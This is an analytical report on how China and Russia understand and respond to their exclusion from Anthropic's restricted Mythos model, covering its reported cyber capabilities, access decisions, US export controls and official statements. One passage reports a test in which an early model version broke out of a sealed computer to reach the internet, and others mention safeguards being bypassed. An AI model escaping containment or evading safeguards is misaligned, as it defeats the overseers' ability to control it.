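# How exclusion from leading US AI models affects the strategy of China and Russia

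## How China and Russia came to be outside the circle of access

On 7 April 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to about fifty organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their own systems first. Within two weeks governments and central banks elsewhere were asking for access or information. Anthropic's rules, however, had shut out companies based in China or Russia even before Mythos existed. How the two states understand and respond to that exclusion has since become a question of international security, because the same model can write a company's software and break into a ministry's network.

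### Using a model and holding it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's skill at cyberattacks to its general strength in programming and reasoning. A country without such a model therefore lacks those broader abilities as well as a cyber weapon.

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough advanced chips can run the model indefinitely without the developer's knowledge. The leading US companies don't publish the weights of their best models. They run the models on their own servers, or on those of a partner such as Amazon, and customers send in text and get text back. A model offered only this way is called a closed model, and its developer can record requests, refuse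 some of them and end the service. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Mythos has always been a closed model. Even the organisations that Anthropic chose reach it over the internet, through Anthropic or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would lose access if the connection stopped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, describes a test in which an early version broke out of a sealed-off computer and reached the internet. Anthropic observed in a footnote that the model had not accessed its own weights, which it would have needed "to operate fully independently of Anthropic". A state that wanted to use Mythos independently of Anthropic would also need the weights.

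Exclusion means being denied permission to use a frontier model. A company can exclude users through its terms of service or its choice of partners, and a government can exclude them by law. All three have restricted access to Mythos.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of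 the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models was especially large in the next step, building a working exploit. The *System Card* describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, whereas Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work on the same flaws. Almost every success used the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's outer layers of protection, so the result is evidence that the model can write exploits, but not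 that it can break into an ordinary user's computer.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials of Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed a simulation built around industrial control equipment. A newer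 version of Mythos Preview later cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Some security specialists thought that the launch oversold the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* quotes Bruce Schneier calling it "very much a PR play", although he also thought that the people panicking about the implications were right. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a FreeBSD operating system bug that Anthropic had presented as a notable discovery. Fort's result is a reason not to assume that every Mythos finding is out of reach for others, but it does not cover the long chains of steps in the British trials, where the gap between models was plain.

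Anthropic said it held the model back because the skill that lets defenders find flaws also lets attackers find them. According to the *System Card*, Anthropic's safety policy did not require this decision. The company wanted to give defenders a head start, but in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) it said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also had a geopolitical reason, arguing in the April announcement that the new capabilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

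### Who was let in

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the model, began with 11 named partners, all American: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use.

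Britain was the only other state with access to Mythos, through its AI Security Institute. Other US allies had to ask for it. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on terms, and the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency spoke with Anthropic's staff but did not get the model, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report from April reprinted by the Miami Herald. For a few weeks, neither Germany nor China had access to Mythos.

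The German government could gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model by negotiating. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. China and Russia are not on the list.

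Older rules already excluded China and Russia. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not use Anthropic's commercial services in September 2025, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any firm, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by companies from a barred country. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel such firms to hand over data or work with intelligence services, and that the firms could use its models for distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese banks were therefore excluded from Mythos in April because of their country, while a German bank without access was still waiting for an individual decision.

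### From the April release to December 2026

Over the following months the US government took a growing part in decisions that Anthropic had at first made alone.

- Late April: the White House opposed a plan by Anthropic to widen access from roughly 50 organisations to 120. As The Next Web recounts, officials feared misuse, and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the service to federal agencies.
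- 2 June: an executive order asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for government testing 30 days before release.
- 9 June: Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests; Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners only.
- 12 June: the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both versions.
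- 26 June: the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. In the same week OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, confined its new GPT-5.6 models to "trusted partners", reportedly at the government's request.
- 30 June: the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.
- Mid-July: the White House launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws together with private companies.
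- 6 October: Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a wider verification programme with three levels of access.
- 19 November: a rule restricting remote use of advanced US chips took effect.

The June order was the first US export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

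The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and describes a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

The episode was a loss for US allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU won an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks and lost it within days. The order changed nothing for China and Russia, which had not been entitled to access before it and did not gain access when it ended. Anthropic's promise that Fable 5 would return "globally" did not extend to them. In July the company repeated that it prohibits access from China, in a statement carried by The Free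 Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. It also called itself the only frontier AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms incorporated abroad, so the restrictions are not equally strict for every US model.

Accounts differ on how much power the White House now has over new releases. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun deciding which companies may use the newest models. One of them expected future partner lists to need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that testing is voluntary and that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, but this is hard to reconcile with the events of June. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* documents a narrower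 government role. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level of access, which covers attack-testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is still open only to vetted organisations, while the public gets the same underlying model, released as Fable 5.2 with safeguards.

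The November rule restricts access to compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Washington already banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries' data centres. The rule is meant to close that route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country under a US arms embargo. China is one such country, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect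 access* (2026) names Russia, Iran and Cuba among the others that the rule affects. Unlike the June order, which kept foreigners from using two finished models for less than three weeks, the chip rule has no end date and affects the ability of Chinese and Russian companies to build their own models.

### Three fears

The April New York Times report covers three separate fears within a few paragraphs: that Chinese banks run software in which Mythos had found vulnerabilities, that Chinese researchers are losing ground, and that countries depend on a foreign supplier's decisions. A remedy for one can do nothing for another or make it worse.

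The fear of attack is that someone with access to the model will use it against a country that lacks it. An attack requires only one hostile user and one unpatched system, and the fear would persist even if Chinese models caught up with American ones. It has some basis. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Patching software and securing networks reduce the danger. Access to Mythos would help a country find its own vulnerabilities, but the United States would still have the model.

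The fear of falling behind does not depend on anyone using the models to attack. It is the fear of going without the software a leading model would have written and the research it would have sped up. Security firms already feel a version of this. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that advantage in their trade used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. An equally good model from any developer would remove this fear, so its strength depends on how long a Chinese or Russian model takes to reach the level of an American one.

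Those who have access, or might accept it, fear dependence. A bank or an army that builds its work around a model on someone else's servers can lose it overnight through a decision it has no say in. In the April report, Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist who advises the Inter-American Development Bank, objected to a company deciding access by criteria that are "opaque and unappealable". In June a government did the same thing to its own allies. Keeping a model's weights on one's own machines relieves this fear, even if the model is weaker.

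Offering Mythos to Beijing or Moscow would therefore ease their fear of falling behind and help them somewhat in defending against attack, but it would also deepen their dependence on the US. The EU experienced this on a small scale when it spent weeks negotiating for the model and Washington withdrew its access after only a few days.

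## The Chinese view: exclusion leaves the country exposed and behind

The most complete Chinese argument against exclusion came from China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm that studies technology markets. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, they set out what Project Glasswing would mean for China's security. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions translated into English, quotes them at length. Security specialists and company founders made related arguments over the following months, and in September the minister who runs China's main intelligence service named Mythos in print as a risk.

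### The same software, without the warnings

The IDC argument starts from software that both countries use. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices rely heavily on open-source programs and general-purpose operating systems, and Mythos has found many serious flaws in them. A foreign company inside Glasswing can learn of a flaw quickly, use the model to write the fix and secure its systems. A Chinese company gets neither the details of the flaw nor advice on repairing it, so its own engineers have to find the flaw and write the patch. This costs more and takes longer, and an attacker can get in until the patch is ready. The analysts also expected criminals and hackers working for states to become stealthier and more efficient as abilities like those of Mythos spread, so more people would be able to exploit the flaws that Chinese defenders were slow to fix.

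IDC's analysts also expected a widening gap in skill between Glasswing members and Chinese security firms. Members share research findings and tools, so their defences improve fast. Chinese firms are excluded from that exchange, have too few specialists in AI security and lack a mature technology on which to model their own. The analysts expected the gap to widen most in areas such as the search for zero-days, and thought China would find it hard to close soon. They feared both attack and falling behind, and falling behind adds to the risk of attack because a security industry that learns slowly leaves its customers exposed for longer.

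IDC sells research and advice to technology companies, so it has a reason to describe problems that call for spending. Its argument holds only if fixes reach Chinese users much later than they reach Glasswing members, but maintainers of open-source programs normally publish their patches for everyone.

Beijing has spent years replacing foreign software with Chinese products, a policy called *xinchuang*, but a Chinese security specialist argued in an essay that this does not reduce the country's exposure. The specialist wrote that China is still sharpening swords while the other side has brought out "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The essay reached English readers through Clark (2026), *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos*, a post to several mailing lists on 12 May. John Clark had heard about the essay and asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to translate an archived copy. He did not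 name the writer, whom he called an AI researcher, although the writer claims long experience in cybersecurity. The essay is therefore evidence of what one anonymous professional thinks, in a machine translation.

The writer's case for fearing attack is stronger than its provenance suggests. The writer argued that intelligence agencies used to need scarce experts to build up a stock of zero-days, and now mainly need computing power. Chinese operating systems and databases contain a great deal of open-source code, including parts of Linux and common encryption libraries, so anyone who searches that code for flaws also finds ways into the Chinese products built on it. But the writer also complained that Chinese companies and agencies often install patches only once a month and buy security products to pass inspections, habits that access to Mythos would not change.

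Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, voiced the same fear at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. He called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and complained that American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems while China could not even "catch a glimpse" of it, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). In the speech, which Sina published as *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), Zhou warned of a "second one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hacking groups sat unseen inside Chinese networks, and he said 360 needed 20 years to solve the problem. In the second, attackers using AI outpace and outnumber defenders. He said an AI might study a patch released in the morning and start exploiting the flaw that evening. Citing unnamed estimates, he added that finding a valuable flaw might cost less than $1,000 in computing.

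The patch example adds to IDC's argument because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. An organisation that installs the fix a week late may be in more danger than before it was published.

Zhou wanted China to have its own model like Anthropic's and did not ask Anthropic for access. Chinese firms could then find and repair flaws in their own software first, and China would have a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like that of states with nuclear weapons. The repairs would threaten nobody, but deterrence works only if the other side believes that its systems are at risk too, so Zhou's proposal would leave Americans more exposed.

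Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026), a briefing on Chinese technology policy, notes that Zhou also used the speech to promote his company's own solution. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), which the financial site marked as company publicity, reports that 360's flaw-hunting product, Tulongfeng, had found 3,432 flaws by the company's count. Regulators had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. Zhou said that the product already matched Mythos, which, if true, would mean that China already had the capability he warned it lacked. His account of how attacks are changing is worth considering as an experienced practitioner's opinion, but his claim of parity is advertising until someone outside the company tests it.

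Other speakers at the conference worried about AI attacks without linking them to exclusion. In *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”*, a report for the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) quotes Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wu argued that defenders who only respond to each attack as it occurs will always react too late to massed attacks by AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, warned that such agents could turn a single weakness into failures across networks and industries. Both spoke of agents in general, and agents made in China would raise the same problem.

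Ma also told Global Times readers that Anthropic had set up Glasswing under the coordination of the US government. In fact, Anthropic made the first decisions on access itself. Those readers would have thought from the first day that exclusion was US government policy.

### If the best models are no longer for sale

Chinese technology media also worried that the best models might no longer be widely sold. Founder Park, a publication for people who start companies, argued that ChatGPT had led everyone to expect the best models to be sold in quantity at prices tens of millions of people can afford. Mythos was the first flagship model that its developer did not immediately offer for sale, and Founder Park suspected that Anthropic might earn more by holding it back. In ChinaTalk's translation, the article says that "collecting protection money makes money too" and includes a mock sales pitch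 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He warns that evil nations will soon have this weapon, offers his model as protection, and tells buyers to wire the money and be ranked by how much they pay and how well their values match Anthropic's.

The author's main point was that trailing labs, Chinese ones especially, should not be expected to catch up soon. The author traced the common belief that they will to a short period in which the leaders sold everything they had. While a leader sells its best model, a trailing lab can distill it and study how it approaches hard problems. Once the leader stops selling, the trailing lab loses both, and it will also learn less from leaks because the leaders will guard their secrets more closely. This gives a French or Korean lab as much reason to fear falling behind as a Chinese one.

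Part of the prediction has come true. Flagship models are still on the market, and Anthropic put a model of this class, Fable 5, on general sale in June. But it sold the model with filters. According to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026), the filters detect questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building frontier models, including attempts at distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Chinese developers had routinely found ways around Anthropic's earlier bans, but Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told Shen that they "might find it nearly impossible now" to use the newest model to speed up their own work. Anthropic withdrew part of its enforcement plan after protests from AI researchers around the world. Founder Park expected sales to end because ending them would be profitable. Sales did stop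 from 12 June to 1 July, but because of the US export order. Anthropic then resumed sales to the public while still refusing Chinese customers. If the filters hold, Chinese labs are in much the same position as if sales had ended.

Two American scholars described similar worries in an April New York Times report that the Miami Herald reprinted. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said that some AI researchers in China had privately expressed concern about falling further behind and missing the advantages of building a foundational model first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called Mythos "the second wake-up call after ChatGPT" for China, and thought that US limits on chip sales were helping to extend the American lead. Ding's remark is second-hand and gives no names or numbers, and Sheehan's is a personal judgement of China's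 position. Both remarks are more credible because they agree with what Chinese writers published in their own outlets, but they don't show how widespread the worry is.

Ordinary users seem calmer. ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese people call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Amodei's views, but that programmers there are still fans of Anthropic's coding tool. It describes the mood in Chinese technology media as "slightly-grudging esteem", with few commentators loudly doubting Anthropic's claims about the model.

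### From silence to a minister's article

The Chinese government at first kept quiet. Two weeks after the announcement, neither Beijing nor Moscow had made a major public statement, according to the Miami Herald. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China was not familiar with the specifics of Mythos and supported a peaceful, secure and open cyberspace. The silence is weak evidence of what officials thought, since they may have been calm, alarmed but unwilling to reveal a weakness, or still working out what the model could do.

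A state think tank spoke earlier and more openly than any ministry. On 4 June Li Yan, who directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, described Anthropic's list of partners as "an exclusive AI club" that kept most countries away from the frontier. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) warned that China's national security would face "grave threats" if others cut it off comprehensively from advanced models, computing resources and technical standards. Li was worried less about Mythos itself than about a general blockade that would include it, and recommended that China avoid dependence by using technology it controls itself. Li also saw an opening for Beijing to present itself as the defender of shared AI. The essay appeared in English on a site about US-China relations, so it was probably meant to persuade foreigners as well as to warn.

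In early August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing were worried about the cyber abilities of Mythos and other American frontier models and saw that such models could serve "as an offensive weapon". It cited people familiar with the matter who asked not to be identified. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces the opening of the story. The officials also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for "normal purposes", which mostly reflects a fear of falling behind.

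The account spread widely, and its wording grew stronger. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* says officials "resent" the refusal, while the version OODA Loop carries says they question it. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, from Hong Kong, and InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), from Ukraine, repeat the same report, so all four outlets rely on the same anonymous sources. The timing also calls for some caution, because the Chinese government might have wanted its anxiety known. Xi Jinping was due in the United States on 24 September, the two governments were preparing talks on AI, and Beijing was drafting possible countermeasures in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

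The worry that Washington might use Mythos offensively has a factual basis. By May the National Security Agency was already testing Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Chinese complaints about the agency are older than the model. Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center and placing tools there that could disrupt it later. Lin was answering American charges of Chinese hacking and did not mention Mythos. After meeting Xi in May, Donald Trump came close to conceding that the US carries out such attacks. He told reporters that Xi had talked about American attacks in China, and added, "You know, what they do, we do too." CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*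 calls the comments unprecedented. A government that already believes the NSA is inside its infrastructure has reason to worry when the agency gets a better tool. Americans are suspicious of China too, since Anthropic accused Beijing in November 2025 of using Claude to automate part of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as one that often signals official thinking. The post accused Claude of covertly monitoring users, and its author objected that American talk of control would make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". This objection expresses a fear of dependence, even though China officially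 has no access to leading US models. The complaint is that Washington and a few firms would set the rules for everyone else's AI by deciding what counts as dangerous.

The strongest official evidence came two weeks later, on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article under his own name in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. He presented them as a sign that AI was making it much easier to find flaws, develop malware and turn both into weapons, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes his forecast of a phase of "vulnerability industrialization,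 fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he gave no example of an attack. He ranked the danger second of six, behind the threat to the political system from people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up hostility cheaply. The other four were espionage and leaked data, foreign technology controls, automated decisions in government, and military uses. The head of the ministry therefore took Mythos seriously enough to name it, and he saw it as one item in a broad account of AI as a threat to party rule. His main fear about Mythos is attack, but his criticism of export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" also raises the issue of dependence. He did not mention China's own hacking. Martin adds that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, without a matching rise in attacks so far.

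### Chinese doubts

Some Chinese commentators thought the danger was less immediate, or came less from the United States. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the technology outlet X.PIN that the flaws Anthropic had described would not yet let someone empty a user's account on Alipay, the payment app. But Wen'an worried that an attack that used to take experts months might soon take an idle amateur a few voice messages. In ChinaTalk's translation, Wen'an approves of Glasswing because it lets large companies check their own systems before such people get the tools. Wen'an fears attacks by criminals anywhere, and therefore concludes, contrary to IDC, that restricting the model protects Chinese users too, at least for a time. An op-ed in GeekPark, the parent publication of Founder Park, also defended Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, while acknowledging that nobody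 yet knew whether it was right.

Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, pointed to the price of Mythos. Once their free credits run out, Glasswing members pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to the model and $125 for every million they get back. The account read the claim that Mythos was too powerful to release partly as real caution and partly as a statement of pricing power by a company that might go public within the year. This is a milder charge than fraud, because a company can profit from a danger that exists, and British tests of Mythos show that its hacking ability is real.

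On 17 April, two months before Zhou's speech, the trade paper *China Electronics News* (2026) reported that people in the industry were calling Mythos a "nuclear-grade" security model. It predicted that Mythos would hurt traditional business at first and then enlarge the market, and that leading Chinese firms with security models of their own would gain most. 360 fits that description fairly well.

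State-linked publications attacked Anthropic's motives more directly. The company had published a paper that portrayed Chinese AI as heavily dependent on American chips and on distilling American models. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper closer to "a public relations or lobbying document" than to independent research, and said it was written to promote Anthropic by belittling its rivals. The newspaper was disputing China's dependence, not Mythos's hacking ability. If Chinese labs depend less on American models than Anthropic says, losing access hurts them less, and there is less reason for Founder Park's worry.

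By August, an article from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) was describing near-panic in American political and technology circles after repeated shocks from Chinese models. This seems to conflict with IDC's view that China cannot soon close the gap. Both could be true if Chinese labs were strong in general-purpose models but weak at finding software flaws. But if Mythos's hacking skill comes from its general ability, as Anthropic holds, a Chinese lab that catches up in programming should not stay far behind in hacking for long.

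## The Russian view: dependence on any foreign model is a danger

Anthropic's rules exclude Russia on the same terms as China, but Russia has no company close to building a rival to Mythos. According to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* (2026), a government monitoring office at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, estimated in December 2025 that Russia was three to five years behind both the United States and China in generative AI. A state body has little reason to exaggerate Russia's weakness. Russian officials can't hope, as Chinese officials can, that their own country's labs will soon make exclusion matter less, so they have to choose between a weaker Russian model and a borrowed Chinese one. President Vladimir Putin has warned against relying on any foreign system.

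### Putin's button

On 26 November 2026 Putin spoke at AI Journey, a yearly conference run by Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development. According to Anadolu Agency's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, he said that the situation had changed radically since his 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that owning the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development. The Russian business outlet RBC treated this as a reversal in *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). In its summary, Putin now thinks that superiority also requires people and autonomous systems to work well together.

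He also gave economic reasons. The best models are increasingly expensive and need giant computing centres, he said, while their commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed", so banks that lend to such projects are taking a risk. The quotation comes from *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a digest of the speech published by the state outlet Sputnik.

This argument suits the leader of a country that cannot afford the best models. A week earlier, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Putin had said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither is good evidence of what he privately believes about Russia's position.

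Putin warned that Russia must not return to a situation "we have already been through", in which someone presses a button and everything stops working. He thought it no less dangerous for outsiders to use a program covertly for their own ends. RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026) quotes him recalling that Russia's partners "simply left" and put its companies in a difficult position. Microsoft, SAP and Oracle suspended deliveries and support after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian customers had been especially exposed. According to estimates in The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, about 90% of their spending on IT infrastructure in 2014 went to foreign suppliers.

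Putin also warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them to millions of users without their noticing. In Anadolu's account, this made domestic AI a question of "the sovereignty of our thoughts and values." A Russian copy of a foreign model would relieve the fear of a shutdown but not this concern about values. The concern also gives a government that censors political speech a justification for controlling what chatbots may tell Russians about their own country.

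Moscow already had a policy of avoiding dependence on foreign AI before Mythos, and exclusion from the model gave it another argument for that policy. At the same conference in November 2025, Putin called critical dependence on foreign AI unacceptable and ordered a central headquarters to direct the industry. On 10 April 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he held a Kremlin meeting on AI and demanded that Russia carry out all the development and training of its foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) adds that the meeting linked AI to national defence. *Putin announced the establishment of a committee to develop Russia's artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee will draw up an AI strategy. Putin was largely repeating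 what he had asked for five months before.

### A club with an entry test

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, made the most ambitious Russian case for a domestic model in November 2025. "AI is like a nuclear project," he told Reuters reporters Fabrichnaya and Bryanski. He said a new "nuclear club" was forming of countries with their own large language models, and he counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI. He thought the leaders would gain as much influence as nuclear weapons give a country.

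Vedyakhin wanted Russia to have at least two or three original models for sensitive work such as online public services, healthcare and education. He ruled out "retrained foreign models". His practical reason was confidentiality, since Russian rules forbid officials to upload state data to a foreign model. Even a mediocre domestic model can meet that need, because a clinic doesn't need the best model to summarise patient records.

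This reason does not fully support the nuclear comparison. A country with a small nuclear arsenal can deter one with a large arsenal because a few surviving warheads would do unbearable damage. A weak language model gives its owner no such threat against a country with a strong one, and the stronger model will probably find more flaws if both search the same software. Membership of Vedyakhin's club would therefore protect Russian data from a foreign supplier but do little to reduce the danger of attack. Vedyakhin acknowledged that Western sanctions limited Russia's computing power and that its gap with the leaders was likely to grow. He also doubted that huge spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, as Putin did a year later.

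### Cutting off and listening in

Putin's two dangers, the button and the covert use of a program, closely match a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. They studied global networks, such as internet infrastructure and the messaging system banks use to arrange payments, in which much of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell. They call this practice weaponised interdependence. States connect because it benefits them, and the connection then lets the state at the centre coerce the others.

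*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the theory to AI. The hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the US export order of June 2026 closed a chokepoint, and that allied countries then began to look for alternative suppliers. They expect this to recur because "coercion invites exit", and repeated coercion speeds up the exit. If a developer already records what its customers type, the panopticon effect needs no government order, although a government would still need a way to get the records.

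Russia fits the theory only partly, because a state can cut off only those who have access, and Russian companies had no permitted access to lose in June. Individual Russians may be more exposed. According to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told a congress of political consultants on 2 December that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. The figure is Rapoport's own, and he used it to support his demand that the state quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. "Foreign" presumably covers Chinese chatbots as well as American ones, so the figure doesn't measure reliance on the United States.

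In December 2025 Igor Ashmanov, a software entrepreneur who campaigns for state control of the internet, told a council that advises Putin that officials were using superior Western models for their daily work and would inevitably leak state secrets. If this is even roughly right, Moscow has more to fear from monitoring than from a cut-off. Officials who use an American chatbot because the Russian one is worse do so by choice, and a formal ban may not stop them.

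The government has mostly tried to steer users towards Russian products. It made ChatGPT harder to access without banning it, according to the researcher Anna Ryzhova on Meduza's podcast. Putin wants every mobile operating system to offer users several models, including Russian ones. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin has gone further for sensitive fields, where the government will allow only Russian AI, according to Life.ru's *Россия не должна зависеть от внешней «кнопки отключения», заявил Путин* (2026).

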